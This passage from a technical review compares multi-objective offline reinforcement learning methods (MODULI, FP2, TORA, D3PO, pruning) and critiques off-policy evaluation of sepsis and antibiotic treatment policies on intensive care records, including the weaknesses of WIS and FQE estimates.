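The network has to extrapolate outside the range of the records. In *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied this using versions of D4MORL with parts of the preference range missing, either as gaps ("shattered" data) or because the data cover only a limited range ("narrow" data). MODULI uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible sequence of future states remains. The weights and the requested return steer this process, and the system then derives the actions.

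MODULI handles unattainable requests by rescaling. A request of 1 on every objective means the best realistic return at those weights, which MODULI either predicts from the non-dominated runs or takes from runs with similar weights. Near w = 0.5 in the earlier example, a request of (1, 1) would mean Middle's outcome. A second network, the *slider*, learns how the generated sequences change as the weights change. For weights missing from the data, MODULI starts from weights the data cover and moves in the learned direction.

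Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on the narrow expert data in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. PEDA's simpler network scored 4.85 on Walker2d and 5.46 on HalfCheetah, about 6 per cent below its results on the full data. MODULI scored 5.13 and 5.74, which nearly matched PEDA's results on the full data.

Yang and colleagues' own model, FP2, learns in three stages. It first trains on a large, mixed set of runs, then on the best ones, which few or no others dominate. Finally, it adapts to new weights or a new robot using a few more runs. It scored higher than MODULI in 11 of 12 comparisons on the expert data, though the median gain over all 36 comparisons was only about 1 per cent. Users can also describe their preference in words, such as "run economically", but the tests used wording from fixed templates, and removing it usually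 made little difference.

In the parts of the preference range that the researchers had removed, FP2 scored 4.87 on Walker2d without any data from those parts and 5.05 after the third stage of training. On Hopper, the third stage lowered the score from 1.95 to 1.89. A hospital could rarely use this stage for unusual weights, because it requires examples of patients treated according to those weights.

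Yang and colleagues also measured how closely the models followed the weights. Their alignment score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the angle between the outcome a model reaches and a reference outcome for the same weights. A right angle gives 0.5. On the shattered Hopper data, FP2 had a hypervolume of 2.01 and an alignment of 0.92 after the first stage. The second stage raised the hypervolume to 2.08, the highest of any method, but lowered the alignment to 0.56. A developer who chose between these two models by hypervolume would pick the one that follows the user's weights less closely.

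Extrapolation probably works better for robots than for patients. A robot's movements change gradually from fast to economical running, so the runs on either side of a gap are a good guide to what belongs in it. Researchers can also check the result in a simulator. But with hospital records, the missing weights may require a treatment that doctors did not give. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) reports that even in a toy resource-gathering task, performance fell at extreme preferences, where overly aggressive behaviour ended runs early.

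### One model for each objective

Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *TORA*, use no preference weights in training. They first train a diffusion model on all the records, then make a copy for each objective and fine-tune it on pairs of recorded sequences so that it favours the sequence with the higher return on that objective. At test time, the system multiplies each copy's noise-removal step by the weight for its objective and adds the results. A hospital could add a new objective by fine-tuning one more copy.

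The justification is a short calculation. Let p₀(x) be the probability of a sequence x in the records and Rᵢ(x) its return on objective i. If the model for objective i should raise the return while staying close to the records, its ideal distribution is proportional to

p₀(x) exp[ Rᵢ(x)/β ],

where β sets how strongly the records hold it back. Raise each of these distributions to the power of its weight wᵢ and multiply them. Because the weights add to 1, the result is proportional to

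p₀(x) exp[ Σ wᵢRᵢ(x)/β ],

which is the ideal distribution for the weighted sum. Multiplying distributions corresponds to adding noise-removal steps, although this is exact only for finished sequences and approximate for the noisy ones along the way.

TORA reached a hypervolume of 6.21 on Ant and 5.16 on Walker2d, close to PEDA, which needs a weight label on every run. TORA doesn't need these labels, which makes it attractive for hospital records, where they don't exist. But its formula favours any sequence with a high return, including those in which a patient recovered by luck. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method has difficulty with highly random environments and with discrete actions, and the usual sepsis problem is highly random and has 25 discrete dose combinations.

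### When the network stops responding to the weights

A network can also accept every set of weights but behave the same way for all of them. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute this partly to conflicts between objectives during training. On simulated robots, the changes that would have improved different objectives opposed each other in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps. Adding the objectives before the update cancelled up to 65 per cent of the learning signal.

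Their method, D3PO, calculates a separate update for each objective, limits its size, and only then applies the weights. It also compares the policy's behaviour at two nearby sets of weights, **w** and **w**′, and adds the penalty

(D − α‖**w** − **w**′‖)²,

where D measures how much the action probabilities differ and the second term is proportional to the distance between the weights. On a simulated humanoid, D3PO's hypervolume was 4.03, compared with 2.08 for the best earlier method. Without the penalty, it found only a single trade-off.

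This penalty is questionable for treatment decisions. In the example, Middle is best at both w = 0.5 and w = 0.6, so the policy should choose it for patients with either weight. The penalty would still push the policy to treat them differently. D3PO also learns by trial and error, with five million steps per robot task, so it can't be trained on hospital records as it stands.

Relabelling can cause a similar collapse. When a run achieves a different trade-off from the one requested, some methods store it again, labelled as if the user had requested the trade-off it achieved. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in 36 combinations of algorithm and simulated task. Relabelling did harm in 19 and helped in one. For example, if a hopping robot falls over after a few steps, relabelling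 trains the network as if the user had wanted that result. After many such runs, the training covers only a small part of the preference range.

Mixing three parts requested weights with one part achieved weights fixed 16 of the 19 cases. The share of preferences for which the policy fell more than 10 per cent below the baseline dropped from 69 to 6 per cent. Hospital records contain only achieved outcomes, so developers who label records from those outcomes would have no requested weights to mix in. Standard relabelling also sets negative returns to zero. If the stay reward were minus the number of days in hospital, every patient's record would get zero weight on short stay.

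The methods differ in what they would need from a hospital:

| Method | Learns from records alone? | Needs weights attached to the records? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDA | Yes | Yes | Simulated robots, and later intensive care records |
| Lin and colleagues' method | Except for 30 trial runs per set of weights | No, estimates them | Simulated robots |
| MODULI | Yes | Yes | Simulated robots |
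| TORA | Yes | No | Simulated robots, cars and drones |
| D3PO | No | No | Simulated robots, building control and other simulated tasks |
| FP2 | Yes | Yes | Simulated robots |

### Using the weights only to discard treatments

Shirali and colleagues' two-stage method uses the weights only to help decide which treatments to discard before training the policy on survival, and the user never enters a preference.

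For the first stage, the method keeps a single vector of Q-values, despite the problem with the maximum. Each update draws a set of weights, selects the best next treatment under those weights, and passes back that treatment's whole vector. In the example, a draw of w = 0.5 selects Middle and passes back (0.5, 0.6). For a user with w = 0.1, this is worth 0.51, although Fast would give her 0.74. The approximation can therefore underestimate a treatment's value but not overestimate it. To limit the error, the method more often draws weights under which that treatment is attractive.

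To prune the treatments in a given state, the method draws at least 75 sets of weights, three for each of the 25 dose combinations. For each set, it picks a treatment at random, favouring those with better scores, and it keeps every treatment picked at least once. A higher value of the setting β favours the best scores more strongly and leaves fewer treatments. The second stage applies conservative Q-learning to the remaining treatments, with a reward of +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

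In a sepsis simulator, where the researchers could run the policies, pruning beat learning from survival alone at every level of strictness they tried. They then used 20,912 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, of which 4,917 ended in death within 90 days. The weights covered survival and four proxy rewards based on changes in the SOFA score and lactate. The table gives off-policy estimates with standard errors, using the best of three settings for each of the two comparison methods.

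| Policy | Treatments left, out of 25 | Doctors' choice among them | Estimated survival return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | – | 51.9 |
| Conservative Q-learning without pruning | 25 | 100% | 35 ± 21 |
| Method restricted to doctors' usual choices | – | – | 51 ± 22 |
| Light pruning (β = 20) | 19.7 | 94.7% | 32 ± 12 |
| Moderate pruning (β = 40) | 11.6 | 83.3% | 41 ± 15 |
| Strict pruning (β = 160) | 4.1 | 49.4% | 66 ± 19 |

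A return of 51.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 24 per cent, and a return of 66 to about 17 per cent. Only strict pruning beat the doctors, and by less than one standard error. Shirali and colleagues note that their estimator favours policies that resemble the doctors', and stricter pruning made the policy more like the doctors'. Pruning made no clear difference on their other measure. With pruning, mortality was 24.2 percentage points higher among the quarter of cases with the lowest Q-values than among the quarter with the highest, compared with 24.6 points without it.

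About half the time, strict pruning also removed the treatment the doctor had chosen. Pruning mostly removed extreme doses and combinations such as little fluid with a high dose of vasopressor. In Satija and colleagues' sepsis data, from the same database, doctors' most common choice was nearly always to give no vasopressor. A much cruder rule that kept only the five combinations without a vasopressor would therefore leave about as many options as strict pruning, and would probably include the doctor's choice more often.

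## Do adjustable policies beat fixed ones on intensive care records?

Researchers have tested most of the adjustable methods only on simulated robots, where they can run a policy and count its rewards. In December 2025, Bansal and Sharma compared adjustable and fixed policies on MIMIC-IV. They could not try the policies on patients, so every result in their benchmark is an off-policy estimate. They used two kinds of estimate, which go wrong in different ways.

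### Reweighting past patients

*Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) keeps the recorded patients and their outcomes but counts some patients more than others. A patient counts for more if the new policy was likelier than her doctors to choose the treatments she received. For each step t of her stay, the method calculates

ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

The numerator is the probability that the new policy gives the recorded treatment aₜ in state sₜ, and the denominator is the probability that doctors give it. Researchers have to estimate the denominator with a separate model, because the records show only what doctors did. The patient's *importance weight* W is the product of these ratios over her whole stay. If G is her return,

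WIS = Σ WᵢGᵢ / Σ Wᵢ.

The products quickly become very large or very small. Three days contain 18 four-hour windows, so a ratio of 1.5 in every window multiplies to about 1,478, and a ratio of 0.7 to about 0.0016.

Suppose the records cover 100 patients, of whom 80 lived (a return of 1) and 20 died (a return of 0). Two of the survivors have importance weights of 60 and 30, and the other 98 patients have weights of 0.1 each, which together make up only about 10% of the total weight. The estimate is then (60 + 30 + 7.8) / 99.8 = 0.98, so the new policy seems to save almost everyone. If the patient with the weight of 60 had died, the estimate would be 37.8 / 99.8 = 0.38.

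The *effective sample size*, (Σ Wᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ², helps detect this problem. It equals the number of patients when all the weights are equal, and here it is about 2.2. A policy that always gives the same treatment in the same state makes the problem worse, because a patient's weight becomes zero if the policy disagrees with the doctors even once. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains that few patients then have any weight, so the estimates vary widely.

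### Predicting the return

*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE), which *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) introduced, needs no importance weights. It trains a network on the records by repeating the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the treatments a′ available in the next state. This is Q-learning with one change. Instead of taking the best next treatment, it averages over the treatments the new policy would give. The policy's estimated value is its average Q-value in the patients' first states.

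A couple of patients can't dominate a fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimate as easily as an importance sampling estimate, so FQE results look steadier. But when the policy chooses treatments that doctors rarely gave, the network has to extrapolate, and the estimate can be badly wrong without any obvious sign. Riachi and colleagues describe this as a choice between high variance with importance sampling and bias with methods like FQE.

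### Three adjustable methods against three fixed ones

Bansal and Sharma's first adjustable method is a modified version of PEDA, the transformer that predicts a treatment from a requested outcome. The other two are forms of conservative Q-learning that take the preference weights as an input. One appends the weights to the state, and the other uses them to adjust signals inside the network.

The fixed methods are conservative Q-learning (CQL), a double deep Q-network (DDQN) and plain imitation of the doctors. Bansal and Sharma trained them only for weights of 0.5 on survival and 0.5 on length of stay, then scored all six methods at eleven weightings from 0 to 1. The paper defines neither reward, so readers cannot convert a lead of 0.05 into lives saved or days of stay.

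The table shows the FQE estimates for PEDA and the fixed methods, with the highest of the four in bold.

| Weight on survival | PEDA | Imitation | Fixed CQL | Fixed DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.588 | **0.601** | 0.590 | 0.567 |
| 0.1 | **0.643** | 0.594 | 0.581 | 0.568 |
| 0.2 | **0.612** | 0.587 | 0.572 | 0.569 |
| 0.3 | **0.615** | 0.579 | 0.564 | 0.569 |
| 0.4 | **0.608** | 0.572 | 0.555 | 0.570 |
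| 0.5 | **0.575** | 0.565 | 0.546 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 | **0.572** | 0.558 | 0.537 | 0.571 |
| 0.7 | **0.573** | 0.550 | 0.528 | 0.572 |
| 0.8 | 0.555 | 0.543 | 0.520 | **0.572** |
| 0.9 | 0.537 | 0.536 | 0.511 | **0.573** |
| 1.0 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.502 | **0.574** |

PEDA leads at weights from 0.1 to 0.7, by at most 0.049, and by no more than 0.004 from 0.5 to 0.7. The fixed DDQN is ahead at 0.8 and above. A fixed method beats PEDA at both ends of the range, where a policy trained for equal weights should do worst. The other two adjustable methods scored between 0.23 and 0.42, below all three fixed methods at every weight.

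A hospital could also switch between two of the fixed policies, using imitation up to a survival weight of 0.4 and the DDQN above that. Averaged over the eleven weightings, this scores 0.579, compared with 0.582 for PEDA and 0.571 for the DDQN alone. On these figures, PEDA's adjustable transformer gains almost nothing over switching between two fixed policies.

The results are different under WIS, where the fixed CQL policy scores 0.883 at every survival weight. PEDA scores 0.016 to 0.030 higher than CQL at a weight of 0 and from 0.6 upwards, but lower from 0.1 to 0.5. From 0.6 upwards, PEDA's confidence intervals are between 0.27 and 0.77 wide, so such small leads are not evidence that it is better. Moving the survival weight from 0.4 to 0.5 raises PEDA's estimate from 0.560 to 0.881, which looks more like noise than a change in treatment. In two rows, the paper's table marks an adjustable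 method as the best although CQL scored higher.

WIS and FQE disagree most about the value of imitation. Because imitation copies the doctors, both estimates should be close to what the recorded patients achieved. On survival alone, the estimate is 0.045 with WIS and 0.529 with FQE, a gap about ten times PEDA's largest lead in the table.

### A curve that bends the wrong way

The scores can also be checked without further data. Each policy's score is a straight line in w, and the best achievable score is the highest of these lines at each w, so it is convex. This means that between any two values of w, it never rises above the straight line joining its scores at those values. The same holds for PEDA's scores if PEDA gives each user the best of its policies for her weights.

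PEDA scores 0.588 when only short stay counts and 0.529 when only survival counts. At w = 0.1, it scores 0.643, which is 0.9 times its policy's short-stay value plus 0.1 times its survival value. If those values were at most 0.588 and 0.529, the score could not exceed 0.9 × 0.588 + 0.1 × 0.529 = 0.582. So if the estimates are right, the policy for w = 0.1 must do better on short stay than PEDA's policy for short stay alone, or better on survival than its policy for survival alone.

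PEDA's policy at a survival weight of 0.1 probably does better on short stay than its policy at a weight of 0. If its survival score were 0.529, its short-stay score would have to be 0.656. If its short-stay score were 0.588, its survival score would have to be 1.138, far above anything else in the paper. If so, someone who cared only about a short stay would get a better result by entering a survival weight of 0.1 than by entering her true weight of 0. This is not a single odd result, because PEDA's scores lie above the straight line between its endpoint scores at all nine weights in between.

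Alternatively, the FQE estimates may be wrong by much more than their intervals suggest. The score at 0.1 is 0.061 above the line, about 30 times the width of its interval, but such narrow intervals are weak evidence of accuracy. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) reports an FQE estimate of 94.38 with a 95 per cent interval from 94.69 to 94.90, which does not contain the estimate. Whichever explanation is right, PEDA's lead at low survival weights is not good evidence that it follows the user's preferences.

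Bansal and Sharma conclude that PEDA can learn "a diverse range of policies along the Pareto Frontier" and that fixed policies fail when priorities shift. Their example is a shift towards reducing mortality, but the fixed DDQN beat PEDA in that case under FQE. They also describe the scores of imitation and CQL as static across preferences, although imitation's score falls from 0.904 to 0.045 under WIS. A fixed policy's score must change linearly with the preference weights, but it can change steeply. On the Pareto frontier claim, the paper reports only weighted scores, which don't show whether any two of PEDA's policies differ in survival or length of stay.

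### A fairer comparison

A fairer test would compare each adjustable model with a set of fixed policies, one trained for each weighting. CQL and the DDQN would each need eleven training runs, while imitation would need only one because it ignores the rewards. Training separate policies on these records is practical. Romero-Hernández and Camara, for example, trained one sedation policy to minimise pain alone and another to minimise pain and mortality.

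The benchmark should also report survival and length of stay separately for every policy, so that all policies can be compared on the same two scales. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* calls it ill-posed to compare policies trained on different rewards by their off-policy values. Likewise, PEDA's scores of 0.643 at w = 0.1 and 0.575 at w = 0.5 don't show that it performs better at 0.1, because the two scores weight survival and length of stay differently.

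Researchers could use these values to calculate the hypervolume and expected utility of each method's set of policies. The table should also include the doctors' own results and the effective sample size of every WIS estimate. Bansal and Sharma report none of these.

### Antibiotics, where laboratory tests show every outcome

Better estimates are unnecessary when the data show what every treatment would have done. A woman with a urinary tract infection needs an antibiotic before test results show which drugs will work. A few days later, the laboratory reports whether the bacteria resist each drug, including those she never took. In *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) used 15,806 samples with these results from 13,682 women at two Boston hospitals. They trained policies on samples from 2007 to 2013 and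 tested them on 3,941 samples from 2014 to 2016.

The policies chose between two first-line drugs, nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and two second-line drugs, ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin. Second-line drugs work more often, but overuse breeds resistance in the population. The reward for a drug was

ωY + (1 − ω)(1 − C),

where Y is 1 if the drug works and C is 1 if it is second-line. A second-line drug is therefore worth choosing only if it raises the chance of success by more than (1 − ω)/ω. At ω = 0.92 that is about 9 percentage points, and at ω = 0.88 about 14. At 0.5 or below, no improvement could be enough, so half the range of weights leads to the same advice, never to use a second-line drug.

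Boominathan and colleagues compared three ways of producing a set of policies. The first gives the cheapest drug that a model predicts will work, with various cut-offs for that prediction. The second, an adjustable system, trains the prediction models once and applies the weight ω afterwards. The third, a library, trains a separate policy for each ω. The adjustable system and the library performed about equally well over a broad range. When the researchers picked policies that used second-line drugs no more than the doctors did, the adjustable system chose an ineffective drug in 9.0 per cent of cases and a second-line drug in 28.2 per cent. The library's figures were 8.9 and 30.4 per cent.

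The first two rules below follow from the paper's resistance rates in the test years (11.0 per cent for nitrofurantoin and 6.4 per cent for ciprofloxacin), but they do not appear in the paper.

| Rule | Ineffective drug | Second-line drug |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin for everyone | 11.0% | 0% |
| Ciprofloxacin for a random 30.4%, nitrofurantoin for the rest | 9.6% | 30.4% |
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
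| Earlier fixed policy | 10.6% | 33.6% |
| Library, policy with moderate second-line use | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Library, policy with little second-line use | 10.7% | 0.9% |

The learned policies beat the doctors on both objectives, but so does giving everyone nitrofurantoin. The policy that rarely uses second-line drugs improves on that rule by only 0.3 percentage points. Individual predictions help more when the policy can use second-line drugs. It then chooses an ineffective drug in 8.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.6 per cent under random allocation. The earlier fixed policy is also a weak baseline, because its designers made it prescribe each drug about as often as doctors did, and doctors often prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which failed against 19.6 per cent of infections.

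Doctors may have had good reasons, such as allergies, to avoid nitrofurantoin in some patients, and the data leave out women whose urine nobody tested for resistance. Boominathan and colleagues also let the policy hand cases back to the doctor, with a bonus for doing so. As the share of cases it handed back rose from 45 to 85 per cent, its reduction in ineffective prescriptions on the remaining cases grew from 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points.

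This is much firmer evidence than the intensive care benchmark offers, because it needs neither importance weights nor a network that predicts outcomes. Lowering ω also reduced second-line use and increased the number of ineffective prescriptions, as it should. But the problem involves a single decision, and no laboratory test can show how a patient with sepsis would have responded to each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor.

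### Random doses that beat the doctors

*Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, finds that evaluation is inconsistent across studies and calls for a standard benchmark. Luo's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (2025), shows how much this inconsistency can matter. Luo ran 17,550 evaluations on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, combining ten policies, nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random seeds. Five of the policies were deliberately naive, such as giving neither fluid nor vasopressor, always giving the maximum of both, or choosing doses at random.

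An evaluation method is probably flawed if it ranks a policy that ignores the patient's condition above the doctors. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the doctors' return was 61.5. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) gave higher returns to three such policies: 86.0 for random doses, 84.3 for no treatment, and 86.9 for picking each dose as often as doctors do overall.

A possible cause is that two of these estimates each rest almost entirely on survivors with stays of one particular length, perhaps on a single patient. With a discount factor of 0.99, a patient whose survival reward of 100 arrives after 17 steps has a return of 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.29, which is exactly the estimate for no treatment. After 14 steps, the return is 100 × 0.99¹⁴ = 86.87, the estimate for the policy that copies the doctors' overall dose frequencies.

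The *doubly robust* estimate combines the two approaches by using importance weights to correct errors in a network's predicted value. In theory, it works if either part is accurate, but both had large errors in Luo's data. The estimates for all five naive policies were between −1 and 0, which would correspond to about half the patients dying. Adjusting the model of doctors' behaviour so its probabilities better matched how often doctors gave each treatment didn't help, because it made the largest importance weights even larger.

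The best method also depended on the reward. A deep Q-network ranked first most often when the reward was based on an early warning score, and CQL did when the reward was based on survival. When the reward used organ failure and lactate, imitation beat all four reinforcement learning methods. Bansal and Sharma's benchmark has only one pair of undefined rewards and no naive policies, so another reward could change its ranking.

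### How long is a time step?

Nearly all sepsis studies divide a stay into four-hour windows. Sun and Tang trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. Survival earned 100 points and death none, so a policy's estimated score can be read as a survival percentage. The doctors' score was 94.09.

Shorter steps mean more ratios to multiply, which shrinks the effective sample size. On the validation data, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps. Among the candidate policies, estimated survival was close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as the sample size grew. A developer who picks the policy with the highest WIS estimate will therefore tend to pick one whose estimate depends on very few patients. Sun and Tang guarded against this by setting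 a minimum effective sample size, though they chose it by hand.

Even so, one policy reached 96.88 on the test data with an effective sample size of 2.19, out of roughly 2,750 stays. Another problem is that one policy scored below the doctors under WIS (90.62) but above them under FQE (96.43). To avoid importance weights of zero, Sun and Tang also evaluated modified versions of their trained policies, which followed the doctors' estimated habits 10 per cent of the time.

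FQE can mislead when the time steps distort the records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* examined insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV. When a nurse measures a patient's glucose and then changes the insulin rate within the same window, the resampled data can make the measurement look like a result of the change. This happened in more than 70 per cent of such pairs. The researchers then trained policies on 30 virtual patients with diabetes, whom they could treat as often as they liked. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician who produced the data. FQE was reasonably accurate on the original data, but on windowed data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

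The simulation covered insulin rather than sepsis, with decisions at random intervals, so the size of the error may differ for sepsis. Still, an FQE estimate based on the same windowed records as the policy can repeat the policy's mistakes. Of 50 healthcare studies the researchers reviewed, 43 resampled their data and 45 relied only on retrospective evaluation.

### Policies designed for evaluation

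Some researchers now restrict a policy so that they can evaluate it better from the records. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate doctors' doses of fluid and vasopressors. The model proposes several of the 25 dose combinations, and a separate network selects the one with the best estimated long-term result, favoring less uncertain estimates. The number of proposals limits how far the policy can move from the imitation model, and the researchers can calculate exactly how likely the policy is to choose each dose.

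On held-out MIMIC-III patients, the policy's doubly robust value was 0.214 higher than the doctors' (95 per cent interval 0.091 to 0.300), and its value was also higher under FQE. It also produced fewer extreme importance ratios than a policy that let the second network choose freely. An adjustable policy could use the same design, but the imitation model would seldom propose the rare doses that suit unusual priorities.

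### When both estimates agree and are still wrong

Neither WIS nor FQE can correct for reasons for treatment that doctors did not record. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. The effective sample size was only 0.21 per cent of the sample, so the researchers ruled out importance sampling and relied mainly on FQE. It estimated a gain of 0.0069 over the doctors, which was barely statistically significant. Adding an intermediate reward raised the estimated gain to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. The researchers asked whether the rewards had picked up differences between patients that have nothing to do with the drugs, although a reader following standard practice could take the result as strong evidence of a better policy.

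Records of vasopressor use in sepsis have a similar problem. Doctors stop the drugs when a patient's blood pressure recovers, but also when a dying patient moves to comfort care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that the records have no label to separate the two. It cites studies in which the share of intensive care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0 to 84 per cent.

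This matters especially for a policy with an adjustable weight on short stay. A patient whose doctors stop vasopressors for comfort care usually dies soon afterwards, so the stay is short. If the stay reward doesn't penalise death, a policy could learn from such patients that withdrawing vasopressors from someone in shock is a good way to shorten a stay. The danger would be greatest at low survival weights. FQE would learn the same association from the same records, and WIS would give the most weight to patients whose treatment matched the policy's recommendations.
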